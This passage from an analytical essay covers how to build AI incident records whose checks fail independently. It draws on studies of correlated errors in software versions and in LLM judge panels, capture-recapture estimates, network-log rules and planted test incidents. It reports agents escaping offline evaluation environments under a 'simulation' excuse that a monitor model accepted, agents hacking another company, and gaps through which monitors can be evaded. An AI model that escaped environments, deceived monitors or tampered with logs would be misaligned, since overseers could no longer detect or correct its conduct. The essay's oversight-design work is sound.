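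Missed incidents would need a separate calculation, restricted to transcripts that people have confirmed contain an incident. If two recorders each miss 10% of incidents, then out of 100 confirmed incidents, both should miss about one if their errors are independent and about four if the correlation is 0.36. A sample of 100 would therefore reveal a strong dependence only some of the time. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.36 from one of 0.26, a gap equal to the average difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, would take around 7,000 confirmed incidents for each pair, more than four times as many as the MIT tracker covers.

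## Designing a record whose checks fail differently

Hardly any company will have enough confirmed incidents to measure how often two recorders miss the same ones, but a company can still choose checks that fail for different reasons. Software engineers facing a similar choice decades ago first tried having several people solve the same problem separately, which helped less than they had expected.

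### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority result. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

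*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

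Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those too.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Language models trained on much the same text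 could share gaps for a similar reason.

The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. They had not concluded that the method was useless. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Redundancy helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. A company would have the same difficulty establishing that its checks fail independently on a kind of incident it has seen only twice.

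Some of the systems that Knight and Leveson describe use a second program without taking a vote. The Airbus A310's flap control disconnects if its two programs keep disagreeing, and a Swedish railway system turns the signals red. Neither system has to determine which program is right. An incident record could similarly send a case to a person when its two recorders disagree, but this would not catch mistakes that both recorders make.

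### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of language models is the modern version of the same idea. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. The models had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

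Kohli measured how many independent judges the panel was worth. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and every two judges' errors have correlation φ, the average of k judges has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

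Nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses as the panel's members would have reached a correct majority about 94% of the time. The real panel was correct 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was correct 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Giving the more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9.

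All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, but 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. A company's reviewers would never see such errors if they read only the cases on which its recorders disagree.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the same kind of task. The panel also reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. That spread matters for severity ratings because people often disagree about them. For a small sample of severity ratings, hiring four people may therefore be the better choice.

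Choosing a panel's members more carefully helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with less accurate ones that made different errors. This made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied by their measure and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. A company would need labelled incidents to find such replacements.

Panels are most useful for correcting one model's quirks. If one judge in nine is lenient towards its own developer, the other eight will usually outvote it. But the company pays for nine models, and the record will still lack most of what they miss together. All of these experiments used short classification tasks, and Kohli notes that the correlation could differ for work such as code review.

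### When every model fails

If a person reads every transcript that at least one recorder flags, the record omits only the incidents that all the recorders miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) defines β as the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right at most 1 − β of the time.

The correlations between pairs of models do not determine β. Suppose three recorders each miss 100 of 1,000 incidents, and any two of them have 10 misses in common, as independence predicts. The number of incidents that all three miss could then be 10, if every pair shares the same misses, or zero, if each pair shares different ones. It would average one if the recorders were fully independent. A company that checked its recorders two at a time could not tell these cases apart.

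Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these may not be real mistakes, since Bradley traced most such unanimous errors to faulty answer keys. The rate of shared failure also depended on question format. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer choices, every model failed on the same 12.7%. Writing an incident summary is more like answering those open-ended questions than taking a multiple-choice exam.

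### The case for one strong model

These results are a good argument for using only the best available model. Chen found that combinations of models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. One model is also cheaper than nine and easier to validate, since a company can use all its human labels to test one prompt. Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy often does more than diversity to reduce shared errors.

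Chen's results also contain the best argument on the other side. On a hard set of questions, the best of 15 models was wrong on 15%, but all 15 were wrong on only 3%. It was hard to know which model to trust on each question, and none of the four automatic methods Chen tried could do that reliably. One of them, GPT-5 mini, sent every question to the same model.

An incident record can have a person make that choice, so a second recorder adds more by raising alarms than by voting. In a majority vote of three, two recorders that miss an incident outvote the one that found it. If any single alarm is enough to bring in a reviewer, the reviewer sees the incident. The reviewer also has to read more false alarms, because any of the three recorders can raise one by mistake.

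A single strong model is a sensible choice for classification, where a person can check a sample of its work. If the company relies on one model for detection, it has no way to learn what the model missed, and even a strong model can accept a plausible excuse. Opus 4.8 was among Anthropic's most capable models when it accepted Mythos 5's claim about a simulation. The money saved by using one model instead of a panel would be well spent on checks that use different evidence.

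*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that even a different kind of judge may make the same mistakes if it reads the same text. On a set of health questions, physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors examined, so ambiguous questions do not explain the shared mistakes there.

### Estimating the misses from two scanners

Capture–recapture, the ecologists' method for counting fish, can estimate how many incidents two searches have missed, but only if the searches are independent.

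In the table, two scanners each find 60 of 100 incidents. The middle row uses the average correlation from Kohli's panel, with counts rounded to whole incidents. The last row uses 0.5, slightly below what Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models.

| Correlation | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
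| 0 | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 72 | 75 | 3 | 28 |

With independent scanners, the estimate is 60 × 60/36 = 100, which is correct. At a correlation of 0.5, the scanners have 48 incidents in common and the estimate falls to 60 × 60/48 = 75. The company has found 72 incidents and concludes that three are missing, when the true number is 28. As the scanners' errors become more alike, the two together miss more incidents, but the estimate of how many are missing falls.

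You can't tell from the counts whether two scanners tend to miss the same incidents. Two independent scanners could produce the same counts from 75 incidents as two correlated scanners would from 100. A third scanner would add more counts, but the number of incidents all three missed would still be unknown. The estimate is still worth calculating because it takes almost no extra work once both scanners have run. When the scanners tend to miss the same incidents, the estimate is too low, so a company should read it as "at least 75".

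The estimate improves if the two searches fail for different reasons, as a scan of transcripts and a list of outside complaints might. Even these are not fully independent, because a serious break-in is more likely than a minor one to show up in both.

### Fixed rules over network logs

All four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations happened in environments that were supposed to be offline. A rule that flagged any outside connection from such an environment would have caught all four if somebody had kept the logs and applied it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a disposable email provider and registered an account with PyPI. Each step needed a connection, regardless of what the model wrote about a simulation. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so applying the rule in real time could have stopped them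 early.

A rule like this applies in the same way whatever excuse a model gives and whichever model family it belongs to. Anthropic's guidance allows its evaluation partners to monitor with either a model or a set of rules.

Rules have their own weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, so a rule for that case would have needed a list of permitted destinations. A rule about outside connections, like Anthropic's first-stage scan, misses harm done on an internal network. Running the rules takes few resources, but somebody has to keep the lists up to date and store the logs where agents cannot edit them.

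### Reading a run with and without its reasoning

Anthropic's monitor tests showed that hiding an agent's reasoning removes persuasive excuses but also admissions of wrongdoing. A company could therefore have its recorder read each run both with and without the reasoning, and send the case to a person if either reading flags a problem.

If a recorder rates a run harmful without the agent's reasoning but harmless with it, the agent's explanation must have changed the verdict. A reviewer can then check that explanation against something outside the transcript, such as a list of authorised targets. Many of these explanations will be true, since an agent often has permission for something that looks alarming.

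Two readings take about twice as much computing as one. The reviewers' time is probably the larger burden, and nobody can estimate it until Anthropic or another developer publishes how often the stripped version flags harmless runs. The evidence for the design comes from three transcripts. The design doesn't protect against falsified tool results, which would mislead both readings.

### Planted incidents

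A company can measure how many incidents its recorder misses by planting a known number of invented ones in its transcripts. If it plants 100 and the recorder finds 80, the recorder's detection rate for incidents like these is probably between 71% and 87%. With two recorders, the company can also check whether they miss the same planted incidents, which would reveal the correlation that capture–recapture cannot detect.

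The method's weakness is that it relies on the phrase "incidents like these", when some kinds of misbehaviour are easier to detect than others. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same request. The monitors' miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Open violations of safety rules were the easiest to detect. Monitors more often missed cases where a hint or a user's opinion had quietly biased the model's answer.

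Yang and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on coding tasks where the misbehaviour was gaming the evaluation rose from 49% to 86%. If the company had planted only insecure code, it would have concluded that this monitor was perfect. Planted incidents should therefore vary in kind, and people who did not build the recorder should write some of them. The incidents should also look real, since a recorder might recognise an obvious test and be more careful with it.

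What a planted incident tests also depends on where the company plants it. An incident given directly to the recorder tests only the recorder, while one created at the source tests the whole path from the agent to the record, which can break at other points. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off blocking and logging on the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and flagged conversations reached no reviewer between May 2025 and April 2026. A better recorder could not have helped because it would have received nothing. Planting one conversation a week on those platforms might have exposed the gap, because the expected flag would never have arrived.

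Planted incidents are fairly easy to run, but realistic ones take skill to write. The company also has to keep a list of them so that it can remove them from its statistics, and the list must be secure because an agent with access to it could defeat the test.

### People reading what nobody flagged

Unlike planted incidents, a random sample of unflagged transcripts can include a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, because the sampling does not depend on any recorder's idea of what an incident looks like.

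If people read 3,000 random transcripts from the roughly 472 million that Anthropic's first-stage scan did not flag, and found no incident, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts contain one. This is because, if a share p contained an incident, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/3000, or 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 470,000 transcripts with incidents.

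Reading the 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than three months. Lowering the limit to 100 transcripts in the whole pool would require reading about 14 million, which would take around 1,300 working years. Random reading alone cannot establish that a pool of this size contains no serious incidents.

A sample is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If one unflagged transcript in 500 showed an agent quietly working around a restriction, a sample of 3,000 would contain six on average and almost certainly at least one. The company can also concentrate on the riskiest runs. If agents had administrator passwords in 100,000 of the unflagged runs, reading 3,000 of those and finding no incidents would suggest that at most about 100 of the 100,000 had any.

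These figures assume that the readers recognise every incident they see. If they recognise only 70%, the limit for the whole pool rises from about 470,000 transcripts to about 670,000. Readers could realistically miss incidents, since reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some of a monitor's correct warnings about training environments. Giving each transcript to two readers would help, and the company could mix in planted incidents to measure how many the readers miss. Human readers also make shared errors, but Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as panels of models.

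### Reports from affected outsiders

Outsiders can reveal incidents that a developer missed or kept to itself. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about internal failures at OpenAI only because its agents hacked another company. A victim's report does not depend on what the agent wrote, which transcripts the developer searched or how its recorder judged them.

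Aviation and medicine provide some evidence that extra reporting channels add information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and US commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that the agency already had. In a study of a hospital emergency room, medical staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families also identified some.

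An outside channel is easy to set up, though somebody has to sort the complaints and match them to incidents already in the record. It doesn't help when victims notice nothing, as in Anthropic's incidents, and a stolen password is much easier to overlook than a bird strike.

### Keeping developers' models away from their own incidents

Barring a developer's model from rating that developer's incidents is meant to reduce leniency, a bias that collecting more incidents would not remove. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system is 2 percentage points better than the old one. If an automatic judge is 3 points less likely to recognise the new version's successes than the old version's, the new version appears 0.25 points worse, and testing more tasks does not correct the error.

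The same arithmetic applies to counts of incidents. If a recorder catches 77% of one developer's 1,020 incidents and 80% of another's 1,000, it will report about 785 and 800, so the developer with more incidents will look safer.

Swapping the raters, so that OpenAI's model rates Anthropic's incidents and Anthropic's model rates OpenAI's, would hold each developer to a different standard. If one model is half a point stricter about everything, the incidents it rates will look half a point worse, even though neither model is biased for or against a developer. A model might also be harsh towards its developer's competitors, and after the swap a competitor's model would rate every incident.

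It would be better to have several models rate every incident. A statistician could estimate each model's general strictness from its ratings of other companies' incidents, correct for it, and then leave out the model's ratings of its own developer. This costs several times as much as using one model, but severity ratings are short and public databases contain only a few thousand incidents. In the tests so far, stronger models showed little favouritism, so leaving out those ratings may not change many final severity ratings. I would give this lower priority than finding missed incidents, although it would also mean that readers don't have to trust a developer to be fair.

 

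### Who should hold the record and who should check it

Other industries rarely leave the incident record to the companies involved or to volunteers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail, dams and medicine. Eight had official or industry systems in addition to any independent databases. The US directory of dam incidents, for example, combines material from several federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. The AI Incident Database has no comparable support, and most of its leading contributors come from civil society.

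These industries also tend to separate reports used for learning from reports used for enforcement. People report their own mistakes more readily if the report cannot lead to a fine, but a regulator needs reports it can act on, so one system seldom does both jobs well. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. AI could have a confidential channel for near misses, run by a body without enforcement powers, alongside compulsory reports of serious incidents to a regulator. The two would need a common format so that an incident reported to both is counted only once.

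The developer will usually have to keep the raw transcripts because they are confidential and numerous. But OpenAI's first selection for the Hugging Face investigation was incomplete, which is a good reason to have an outside checker choose which transcripts outsiders read. The checker should draw the random sample of unflagged transcripts, plant some of the test incidents without telling the recorder's team, and compare the list of searched runs with the network logs.

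METR has asked for part of this. According to the news site The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically, investigate the most serious ones in depth, and have independent researchers conduct or closely review those investigations. METR published its proposals, including the access that investigators might need, in July 2026, two days before its staff first went to OpenAI. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it look for gaps in the company's search. But both companies invited the investigators, and another developer could decline to do so.
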